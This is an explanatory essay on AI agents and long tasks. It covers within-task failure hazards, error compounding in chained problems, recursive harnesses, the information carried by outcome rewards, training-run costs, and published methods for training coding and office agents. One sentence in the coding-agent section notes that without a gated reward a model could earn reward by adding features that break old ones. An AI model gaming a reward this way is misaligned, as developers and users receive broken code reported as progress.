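The hazard can appear to decline even when it is constant within every task, so a declining hazard doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that half the tasks in a test have a half-life of 10 minutes for some model, and the other half 160 minutes. The model's average success rate is 45% on 40-minute tasks and 36% on 80-minute tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would predict 20% (45% squared) on the 80-minute tasks. The hazard seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Zhao (2026),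 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual horizon curves, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao learns more about how the hazard changes during a task by using repeated runs of the same task. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, the matching single-run task is less than twice as long, and if it falls, more than twice as long. METR's data contained no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, runs made at different times suggested a rising one. In the second release, nine of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

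A rising hazard could mean that errors build on one another within a task, or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately difficult for models. METR's data can't separate these explanations because each task has only one length. Researchers would need to test models on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Zhao's analysis also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which the data can't confirm.

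### Following a known plan

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the test measures only *execution*, the model's ability to carry out a plan it is given.

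All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Larger models sustained correct totals for considerably more turns, even though the task needed no extra knowledge, but their per-turn accuracy also declined.

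The decline might have come from the longer history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues think this happens because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

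Errors therefore make further errors more likely, so the steps aren't independent, and the dependence makes long tasks harder. Yet the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that didn't think.

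Thinking also lets a model do many more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues increased the number of words per turn until accuracy dropped below 80%. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle even four words when it answered directly. R1, the version trained to reason, handled more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. This is good evidence that long-horizon competence grows from short skills, because R1's reinforcement learning was largely on short problems. But the test measures a narrow kind of competence. An ordinary program could compute the total in one line, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

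### Chaining short problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested the arithmetic on problems that require some thought. They linked school-level word problems so that each answer feeds the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that, and the buyer is $5 short. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to each of two friends twice a week, and the final answer is the number of pages written in a year, 1,040. The model sees all the problems at once, and its reward depends only on the last answer.

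Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues then compared several kinds of reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. The table shows percent accuracy by the number of problems in a chain.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
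|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predicted from independent errors | 82.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 38.9 |
| None, measured | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Chains of one to five, in order of length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems improved the model's accuracy on those problems but hardly helped it solve chains of them. Motwani and colleagues explain this by adding a second factor to each step, σ, for skills that only a chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier results. If p is the chance of solving a single problem, the chance of solving a chain of two is p² × σ. In the table, σ was 0.51 before training and 0.49 after training on single problems. It rose to 0.79 after training on gradually longer chains, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86, so most of the improvement on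 two-problem chains came from σ. Some of the initial shortfall in σ may come from the way the problems were joined, since inserting a calculated number can make a familiar problem look odd.

The gains extended somewhat beyond what the models were trained on. A model trained only on chains of one and two problems improved from 20.1% to 28.6% on chains of three and from 3.6% to 6.3% on chains of five. The model trained on up to five problems improved from 0.8% to 3.2% on chains of seven, and it stayed ahead of the untrained model even with 128 attempts per chain. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on the single problems. These improvements came from short material and a reward for the final answer alone. Still, a model that solves 86% of single problems would solve 47% of five-problem chains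 if its errors were independent, and the actual rate was below 10%.

Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning deepens this skill. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports controlled programming experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models learned to combine operations during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning preserved the skill without extending it to longer combinations. The *h1* model could solve a third of two-problem chains before training, so it may have had the kind of head start that made reinforcement learning effective in the earlier studies of combined skills.

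### Harnesses that keep each call familiar

If long histories cause models to fail, a developer can change what goes into the prompt. In July 2026, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued in a blog post that much of the generalisation can come from the harness. An ordinary agent reads its entire history before every action, so late in a long task its prompt is unlike anything in its training. They proposed a harness that gives each call to the model a short prompt like those it was trained on, even when the task as a whole is new. They describe such a call as *locally in-distribution*.

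Their main example is the *Recursive Language Model*. The harness stores the long material outside the prompt, as data in a programming environment. A root model writes code that cuts the material into pieces, calls a fresh copy of the model on each piece, and combines the answers. For example, to count how many of the thousands of questions in a file are about places, the code can send small batches to copies for labeling and then add up the labels. If the file is eight times as long, the same code makes eight times as many calls, each no harder than before.

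Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and evaluating it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short versions during training, but its gains carried over poorly to the long ones. With the recursive harness, it learned more slowly, but its scores on the long versions rose along with those on the short ones. A harness that only let the model write code also did well when a program could solve the whole task, such as tracing paths through a network, but success depended on the recursive calls when each piece needed reading and judgment.

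Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer an explanation. A model that reads the full history can learn a shortcut, such as copying a nearby number that happened to equal the answer throughout training. The shortcut fails on longer tasks, where the number means something else. A model that sees only the current subproblem can't learn this shortcut. They found that the full-history model caught up on tasks like those in training, given enough data, so isolating subproblems helped mainly on longer tasks. *Reasoning Cache* reports a related result for reasoning itself. Its method generates text in repeated rounds and uses the model's ability to summarise, which lets models trained on short outputs keep improving at about ten times that length.

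Zhang and colleagues also tested the p^n formula directly. They took 87 tasks that their best model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into random sequences of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If errors were independent, the model would complete 0.975^4, or about 90%, of the sequences, and somewhat more because it had two tries at each task. It completed 55%. Picking tasks the model had done well on probably overstates its true success rate, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. The researchers then trained the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, which raised the completion rate to 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt without the training lowered the rate from 55% to 47%. A harness can therefore restore some of the independence that the formula assumes, but the model has to learn how to use it.

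Results were weaker on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share the structure of the training tasks. Training on the short tasks raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average in the recursive harness from 15.3 to 22.3, about what it scored without the harness. The harness alone raised a stronger 27-billion-parameter model's average from 30.5 to 46.1, but the short-task training added only 2.4 points. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model that had seen examples of each kind of task, work out how to divide up each kind and build practice tasks that the same method would solve. Training the 27-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to these practice tasks raised its average to 58.5, and the resulting model is called RLM-27B.

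### Choosing the steps

Dividing a task the wrong way can produce a wrong answer even if every step is correct. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, gives an example with a set of emails. A model can count the emails that contain a link by counting them in each batch and adding the totals. If it counts senders the same way, it double-counts anyone who sent emails in two batches. Hurley tested whether training in the recursive harness makes a model add up batches when it shouldn't. The trained and untrained models made this mistake equally often. But the test had only 13 pairs of tasks, and the models' relative accuracy changed so much with the random seed that the result is weak evidence either way.

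In the emails, someone who knows the right answer can at least see the mistake. The p^n model takes the list of steps as given and assumes the language model can repair only errors it notices. Sinha and colleagues deliberately supplied the plan, and Motwani and colleagues listed the problems in order. In a project with slow feedback, the main difficulty may be deciding what the steps should be.

Suppose a project requires 693 routine steps, which a model gets right 99.9% of the time, and ten decisions about what to build, which it gets right 80% of the time. If every step and decision must be right, the routine work has a 50% chance of success and the decisions have an 11% chance (0.8^10), so the project succeeds about 5% of the time. Making the routine work flawless would raise this only to 11%. In practice, a company can survive some bad decisions and change course, but it first has to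 find out that they were bad. A failed test shows a programmer the error within seconds, so repair can work well on large software projects with thorough tests. A poor choice of market may look like slow progress for a year, and the company can't correct it until someone recognises it as a mistake.

More practice at short steps would raise p, and perhaps r for errors that show up quickly. It would do little to teach a model which of two reasonable plans will look better in a year, because no reward in its training depended on that. Developers could try to supply such a reward by training on much longer episodes, if each episode taught the model enough to justify its cost.

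## How little one long episode teaches, and what that costs

An agent can spend millions of tokens on a long task and receive a single grade at the end. Since 2025 several writers have argued that a model learns so little from such a grade that training on the outcomes of long tasks is extremely inefficient. If they are right, developers may have to rely on short tasks or substitute signals, whether or not those work well.

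### Bits per token

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value is 1 when p is 0.5. It falls towards zero as success becomes very rare or almost certain, because the result is then easy to predict.

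A low success rate p causes a further problem in group relative policy optimization, which learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem. All G attempts in a group get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, and the group then produces no update. The table uses groups of eight.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Attempts per bit, at least | Chance that a group of eight is silent |
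|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 43% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12.4 | 92% |

At a success rate of 1%, the developer learns from only one in thirteen of the groups it pays to run. Larger groups help, but even with 64 attempts per problem, the developer would learn nothing from 53% of the groups.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford divides the information gained from an episode by the episode's length. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a later release used about 23,000. Training on such problems therefore yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Agent tasks are much longer. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people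 about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on each task, which would make the yield less than one bit per million tokens.

In pre-training, by contrast, the model predicts each token and is then given the real one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and also using the preceding text reduces it to about 3. Pre-training therefore offers roughly 30,000 times as much information per token as training on long reasoning, and about three million times as much as training on 1.5-hour tasks. Ord also cites a warning from Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, that a model trained on month-long projects would get only one bit per month of work.

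Dwarkesh Patel adds that the success rate is lowest when the model has the most to learn. If a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of naming the right word, grading one guess provides less than 0.0002 bits of information, while showing the model the word provides 16.6. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model that learned only from rewards would spend most of its training at success rates where rewards provide almost no information. Something else, usually pre-training, has to raise the success rate first.

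By the same formula, a task that the model passes 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it passes 1% of the time. This makes it hard to train for high reliability, and Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99%.

### Effective horizon length

A version of this argument predates reasoning models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the biological anchors report, compared the computation AI might need with the computation in brains to estimate when AI would transform the world. One of its terms was the *effective horizon length*, how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model makes its performance better or worse (definition quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, meaning time as the model experiences it.

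The effective horizon is how long it takes to get a useful training signal, whereas METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do. The effective horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for founding a company. Cotra's definition also covers factors that Ord's division leaves out, such as how much chance affects the result and whether some rare situations matter a great deal. In her model, training computation grows in proportion to the effective horizon, so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much computation.

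The forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, traces most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the actual figure was about 3. The horizon mattered much less, because the estimates spanned about twelve powers of ten and the longest and shortest horizons roughly cancelled out. The forecast's error is therefore weak evidence against the idea of an effective horizon. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that models trained on short horizons might be enough to automate AI research.

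### What a training run would cost

A rough estimate shows how much the length of the tasks matters. It rests on four assumptions:

- The number of tokens grows in proportion to human working time, starting from Ord's guess of a million for 1.5 hours.
- The run has 5.3 million attempts, as R1-Zero's did.
- Generating and training on a million tokens costs $5.
- The model writes 100 tokens a second and never waits for its tools.

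| Human time per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of the run | Writing time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1 million | $5 | $27 million | 3 hours |
| 8 hours | 5.3 million | $27 | $140 million | 15 hours |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 111 million | $560 | $3 billion | 13 days |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 1.3 billion | $6,700 | $35 billion | 5 months |

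Counting operations leads to a similar result for the eight-hour run, which would generate about 28 trillion tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token and train on it, so the run would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about twice Ord's figure for pre-training a model from 2025.

The guess about tokens could be several times too high or too low, and the price leaves out the cost of repeatedly reading a long history and of creating the tasks. If a developer wanted 10,000 different eight-hour tasks and a specialist took a week to build and check each one, that work would take about 200 person-years.

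Even so, the leading AI companies could afford to train on day-long tasks. Month-long tasks would require a very large investment, and almost no one could afford year-long tasks at these prices. The most doubtful assumption is the number of attempts, which depends on how many bits the model has to learn.

### What a bit is worth

R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits of information, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out. At 3 bits per token, pre-training provides that much in fewer than two million tokens, or about fifteen novels. Yet R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and nobody would expect training on fifteen more novels to do that. Bits from rewards must therefore improve performance far more than bits from ordinary text, at least on the rewarded task.

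In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning can work with the very little information in a reward because all of it concerns success. Pre-training teaches a model to predict everything in a text, and most of that is irrelevant to success at a particular task and acts as noise. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be almost impossible in pre-training.

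Millidge's best evidence comes from comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation uses the same texts and gives feedback on every token, so judging by the number of bits, it should work much better, but Millidge says it works less well. Although he offers this as general experience and gives no experiment, the comparison is the right one because only the objective differs.

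Ord accepts that some bits are worth more than others, and that the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little. He thinks the shortage of information will make models narrow. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects models trained mostly by reinforcement learning to show fewer abilities that their developers never trained for. Millidge agrees that such training doesn't generalise far, but argues that pre-training doesn't either, and only seems to because the internet covers so many subjects. This would support Amodei's plan of training on a broad range of tasks, although the developer would have to pay for each kind of task separately.

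A bit can also be less useful than it seems. Suppose a model is choosing between two business plans, one that succeeds 55% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. Either plan's success is close to a coin toss, so the formula gives almost a full bit per outcome. But most of that information reflects luck, and only about 0.007 bits of it indicates which plan is better. So the model needs about 140 attempts to gain one bit about the choice, which would cost nearly $80,000 at the prices above for month-long episodes. In mathematics, the same reasoning leads to the same answer every time, so luck affects the reward much less. Reinforcement learning's success in mathematics may therefore lead us to overestimate how much a model can learn from each bit in business strategy.

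### How many bits a model needs

If a model can already produce a thousand approaches to a problem, it needs only about 10 bits to pick out the best one, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. If it has learned nothing useful for the problem, it needs many more. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this second case with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise an arbitrary number between 1 and N. As predicted, the model could learn the number from a single example that showed it, but with only right-or-wrong feedback it needed more and more episodes as N grew.

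Language models are usually much closer to the first case, as experiments with *low-rank adapters* show. An adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. The *rank* sets how thin they are, and the minimum is 1. Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well with rank-1 adapters as with full training, but in supervised training small adapters fell behind on large datasets. The company had expected the reinforcement learning result because the rewards contain few bits of information compared with the number of parameters in an adapter. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward, and the smallest adapter for that model had 3 million parameters.

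In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level word problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers by imitation raised it only to 83%. The reinforcement learning involved about 90,000 attempts, and so at most 90,000 bits of reward, but the result fit in 208 bits.

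Some of that improvement may be in how the model presents its answers, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from an earlier study. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters on harder mathematics raised the average over six tests from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2, so the 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the full gain. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed larger updates.

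These results support part of the argument about bits but also answer it, because a long episode may teach very little and still teach enough. They also fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do, since 26 bytes can't hold a new field of mathematics. They don't show that 26 bytes would be enough to make a model good at running a company.

That depends on what the model has learned beforehand. Millidge thinks that ordinary internet text has too few examples of agents at work, so developers add *mid-training*, a stage of supervised learning on text that resembles the behaviour they want. This raises the success rate enough for rewards to be informative, and it leaves less for the model to learn from rewards. Mid-training works best where good examples exist. Developers can collect or generate many examples of a week of programming, but there are few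 complete records of a year of good strategic decisions, where each bit of reward also takes the most resources to obtain.

### Getting more from an episode

One reward adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, so a model can learn about many decisions at once. But all the adjustments come from the same reward, and spreading it across tokens doesn't create more information. Morris and colleagues note that the effects of irrelevant features cancel out only over repeated attempts.

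The effects of other decisions take longer to cancel out in long projects. In a simple case where the result depends equally on n independent decisions, it takes roughly n attempts to see whether any one decision helped, because its effect is small compared with the combined effect of the others. The same attempts can be used to judge all n decisions, but a project with ten times as many decisions still needs about ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long, and therefore about a hundred times as many tokens. Real projects should be easier because many decisions repeat. A model that learns to test its code before moving on can apply the habit thousands of times in one project.

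Developers can also make the reward more detailed. A score with ten equally likely levels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Partial credit, where the reward is the share of a task's checks that an attempt passes, also leaves fewer groups without a training signal, because eight failed attempts will often get different scores. Ord calculates that a 32-bit number as the reward could carry up to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Even 32 bits per million tokens is about 100,000 times less than pre-training provides.

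People learn much more from a failed project than the fact that it failed. A founder whose company fails has heard customers' objections and watched a product launch go badly, and Patel argues that very little of an experienced founder's knowledge comes from whether earlier companies succeeded. An agent encounters similar events during an episode, but outcome-based training changes its weights only according to the final reward. The limit of one bit per episode therefore comes from the training method, and an agent could learn more if developers found a way to train on the far larger amount of information in the episode itself.

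### Does the inefficiency show up in practice?

If rewards carry so little information, adding more reinforcement learning should bring small returns. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025, revised the next month) argues that it does. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation to answer each question raised o1's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training computation. This fits a later chart covering o1 and o3, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training computation increased 10,000-fold.

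Ord concludes from this and earlier estimates that a gain like the one between successive GPT models, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training as the last, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Early reasoning models improved cheaply because their reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 model appeared to have used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, based on a chart from the company. From that point, increasing reinforcement learning another tenfold makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this kind of scaling became impractical.

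The shortage of bits can't explain all of this. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, it would need more computation to reach any given score, but each tenfold increase in computation would still bring the usual gain. The gains would be smaller only if the inefficiency grew during training. Longer episodes could cause that. If attempts become longer in proportion to how many the model has already made, 100 times as much computation allows only 10 times as many attempts.

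Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply, accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from models making good use of longer outputs, but gives several reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. (For his revised version, he found a copy with relative numbers, which confirms the 100-fold range.) The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of group relative policy optimization. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget.

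Epoch AI also argues that high running costs don't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell less than the token count, to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

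Epoch AI is right that there is little evidence for an exact figure. Progress in the months after Ord's essay also gave no sign that the method had reached its limit. Early in 2026, Cotra found that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. But such progress can't settle the dispute, because companies don't publish how much of it came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better algorithms, tasks or base models.

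### Waiting for the result

If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the eight-hour run in the estimate would cost $14 million instead of $140 million. The time needed to play many long episodes is a separate problem, but developers can reduce it by paying for more machines. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play. A million copies of a model could play them in about 14 months, and a faster simulator would shorten that further.

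Part of the delay remains because updates have to happen in order. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, each using fresh attempts by the latest version of the model. If each step had to wait 15 hours for an attempt at an eight-hour task, the training would take almost 18 years. A developer can avoid this by using fewer, larger steps: the same 5.3 million attempts in 100 steps would take about two months. Starting new attempts before the last update is ready also saves time, but those attempts come from an older version of the model, and Millidge notes that reinforcement learning on language models is unusually sensitive to out-of-date attempts. Faster chips would also reduce the delay.

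More chips can't make customers decide sooner whether to renew a contract, or make a drug trial finish early. If a result takes a year to arrive, a developer could run 10,000 projects at once and have up to 10,000 bits of information at the end of the year. The results would contain less information than that count suggests, because the projects share one economy and a recession could make many of them fail whatever the models did. They might still be enough for a substantial update, but testing whether the updated model does better would take another year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced it.

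Training may not need episodes that long. Cotra argues that very few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. Most software projects that take many months are closer to a collection of tasks of a few weeks each, and teams already divide them that way. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others carried out the parts. She doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that a list of tasks can't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for others to carry out might take two months.

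Developers could then train mostly on the parts, which give results in days. Feedback on how the project was divided would still be slow, because a bad division may not cause trouble until months later, when the parts don't fit together or turn out to be the wrong ones. To train a model to divide projects, developers would have to either wait for the outcome or find a way to grade the plan before anyone carries it out.

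## How models are trained on tasks that last hours

Developers already train agents on episodes of hundreds of actions, and some have published enough detail for a reader to follow one episode from the task to the change in the model's weights. Most of the problems they describe get worse as episodes get longer. Their remedies mostly give long tasks some of the advantages of short ones, such as frequent successes and quick checks, so the remedies work best where a computer can check, copy or restart the task.

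### One episode, from task to update

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe a fairly simple example in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. At the data company Surge AI, they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The agent has to make a requested change to a real codebase in 1,000 of these tasks and produce a specific result using the command line in the other 700.

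An episode starts with a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that contains the codebase. The model reads the request, reasons, and writes a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the model's context (the text it can read), and calls the model again. This continues until the model finishes or the context reaches 262,144 tokens.

The sandbox then runs two sets of tests. One set checks the requested change, and the agent never sees these tests. The other checks that the features that worked before still work. The reward for a codebase task is:

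R = (1 if all the old features still work, otherwise 0) × (share of the new checks passed)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and fails one of 100 tests of old features scores 0. Without this penalty, the model could earn reward for adding new features that break old ones.

The second factor is partial credit, and there was plenty of partial success to reward. On DeepSWE, a benchmark where models add new features to existing codebases, the untrained model's failed attempts passed a median of 86% of the new checks.

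For each round of training, the system runs eight attempts at each of 16 tasks and compares the rewards within each group of eight. It ignores the text that tools produced, since the model didn't write it. It also has to keep the update small. Group relative policy optimization does this token by token, but single-token probabilities are unstable in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Mehta and colleagues used a variant called GSPO, which measures the change over the whole attempt:

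s = (probability of the attempt under the updated model ÷ its probability under the model that wrote it)^(1/number of tokens)

This is the geometric mean of the change per token. Once s leaves a narrow range around 1, the model gains nothing from moving further in that direction.

The run lasted 108 rounds, or about 13,800 attempts, on 64 graphics processors. R1-Zero's training used nearly 400 times as many attempts. The model's DeepSWE score still rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The run would have used only about 3.6 billion tokens even if every attempt had filled its context, compared with 28 trillion in the earlier estimate for eight-hour tasks. The result supports the view that a capable model needs few bits of reward to improve. It doesn't show how much the gated reward contributed, because Mehta and colleagues didn't report a run without it.

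### Finding something to reward

Kimi K2.7 Code was good enough to start reinforcement learning directly, but weaker models may fail almost every attempt. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues had this problem when they trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers (*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, 2026). A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. In a test with four attempts per task, the model fully completed only 16.8% of the tasks at least once.

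The team therefore began with a *supervised warm-up*. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, attempted the same tasks, and the Qwen model learned to imitate 3,000 of Kimi's attempts that scored above 0.9. The team then trained the Qwen model with reinforcement learning. After both stages, it solved 11 of 40 similar tasks kept out of training (27.5%), up from 4 (10.0%). The team did not measure how much each stage contributed.

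It also gave partial credit and set a minimum reward for effort. An attempt that passed less than half of its checks received at least 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, plus small additions for finishing normally and using a variety of tools, up to 0.40 in total. With these changes, 82.7% of the tasks produced some reward. Fewer tasks than that taught the model anything, because eight attempts that all receive the same minimum still have identical rewards. The minimum also hides progress, since an attempt that passes 10% of its checks can receive the same 0.40 as one that passes 35%.

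Another approach is to start with short episodes and lengthen them. *AgentGym-RL*, a system for training agents in games, websites and simulated laboratories, limits the number of turns. When its developers allowed ten turns from the start of training on search questions, the model often fell into repeating useless actions and training collapsed. A limit of five turns was stable but kept the model from solving harder questions. They therefore began with a low limit h and raised it at regular intervals:

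h(next phase) = h(current phase) + δ

With this schedule, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 38.2% on the search questions, up from 18.8% before training. Its average gain across all the environments was 33.65 points. Both gains are measured against the model before training, so they include the ordinary benefits of reinforcement learning. Ten turns is also far fewer than hundreds of actions, although *h1* found a similar benefit from gradually lengthening chains of mathematics problems.

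Developers also need enough tasks of suitable difficulty. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), one model, the proposer, invents tasks for another, the solver. The proposer explores an environment, completes something, and describes what it did as a task. The system saves the state the proposer reaches after each subtask. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the right final state. Otherwise, its reward is the share of the saved states it reached.

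If eight attempts all fail, and each is equally likely to have completed zero, one or two subtasks, the chance that a reward based on completed subtasks is the same for all eight is 3 × (1/3)^8, or about 0.05%. With a pass/fail reward it would be 100%. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver completes about half the time, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of the tasks. Reinforcement learning on human-made tasks reached 62.65%, using data that AppWorld's developers had spent five months creating. Self-made tasks can therefore replace most of the human work in an environment that records its own state exactly. A goal such as gaining a customer's trust would be much harder to save as a state for the solver to match.

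### Working out which steps helped

Once some attempts succeed, training still has to identify what made them succeed. This is difficult because attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a model trained by Cursor, the maker of a programming tool. If a model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

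Cursor's remedy is to add a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. The hint changes the model's next-token probabilities, and Cursor then trains the model to match them at that turn without the hint. This provides feedback on a single action in a very long attempt, but someone or something has to recognise the mistake first, which is easy when a tool is missing but hard when a plan is poor. Cursor does not report separately how much the hints helped.

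Comparing different actions taken in the same situation can also isolate a good decision. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GiGPO, which compares whole attempts, as usual, but also compares the actions taken from environment states that recur. If several attempts reach the same page of search results, for example, the method can compare what happened after each choice of link. Two attempts to write a large program are unlikely to be in exactly the same state after their first few edits, so the method has less to compare there.

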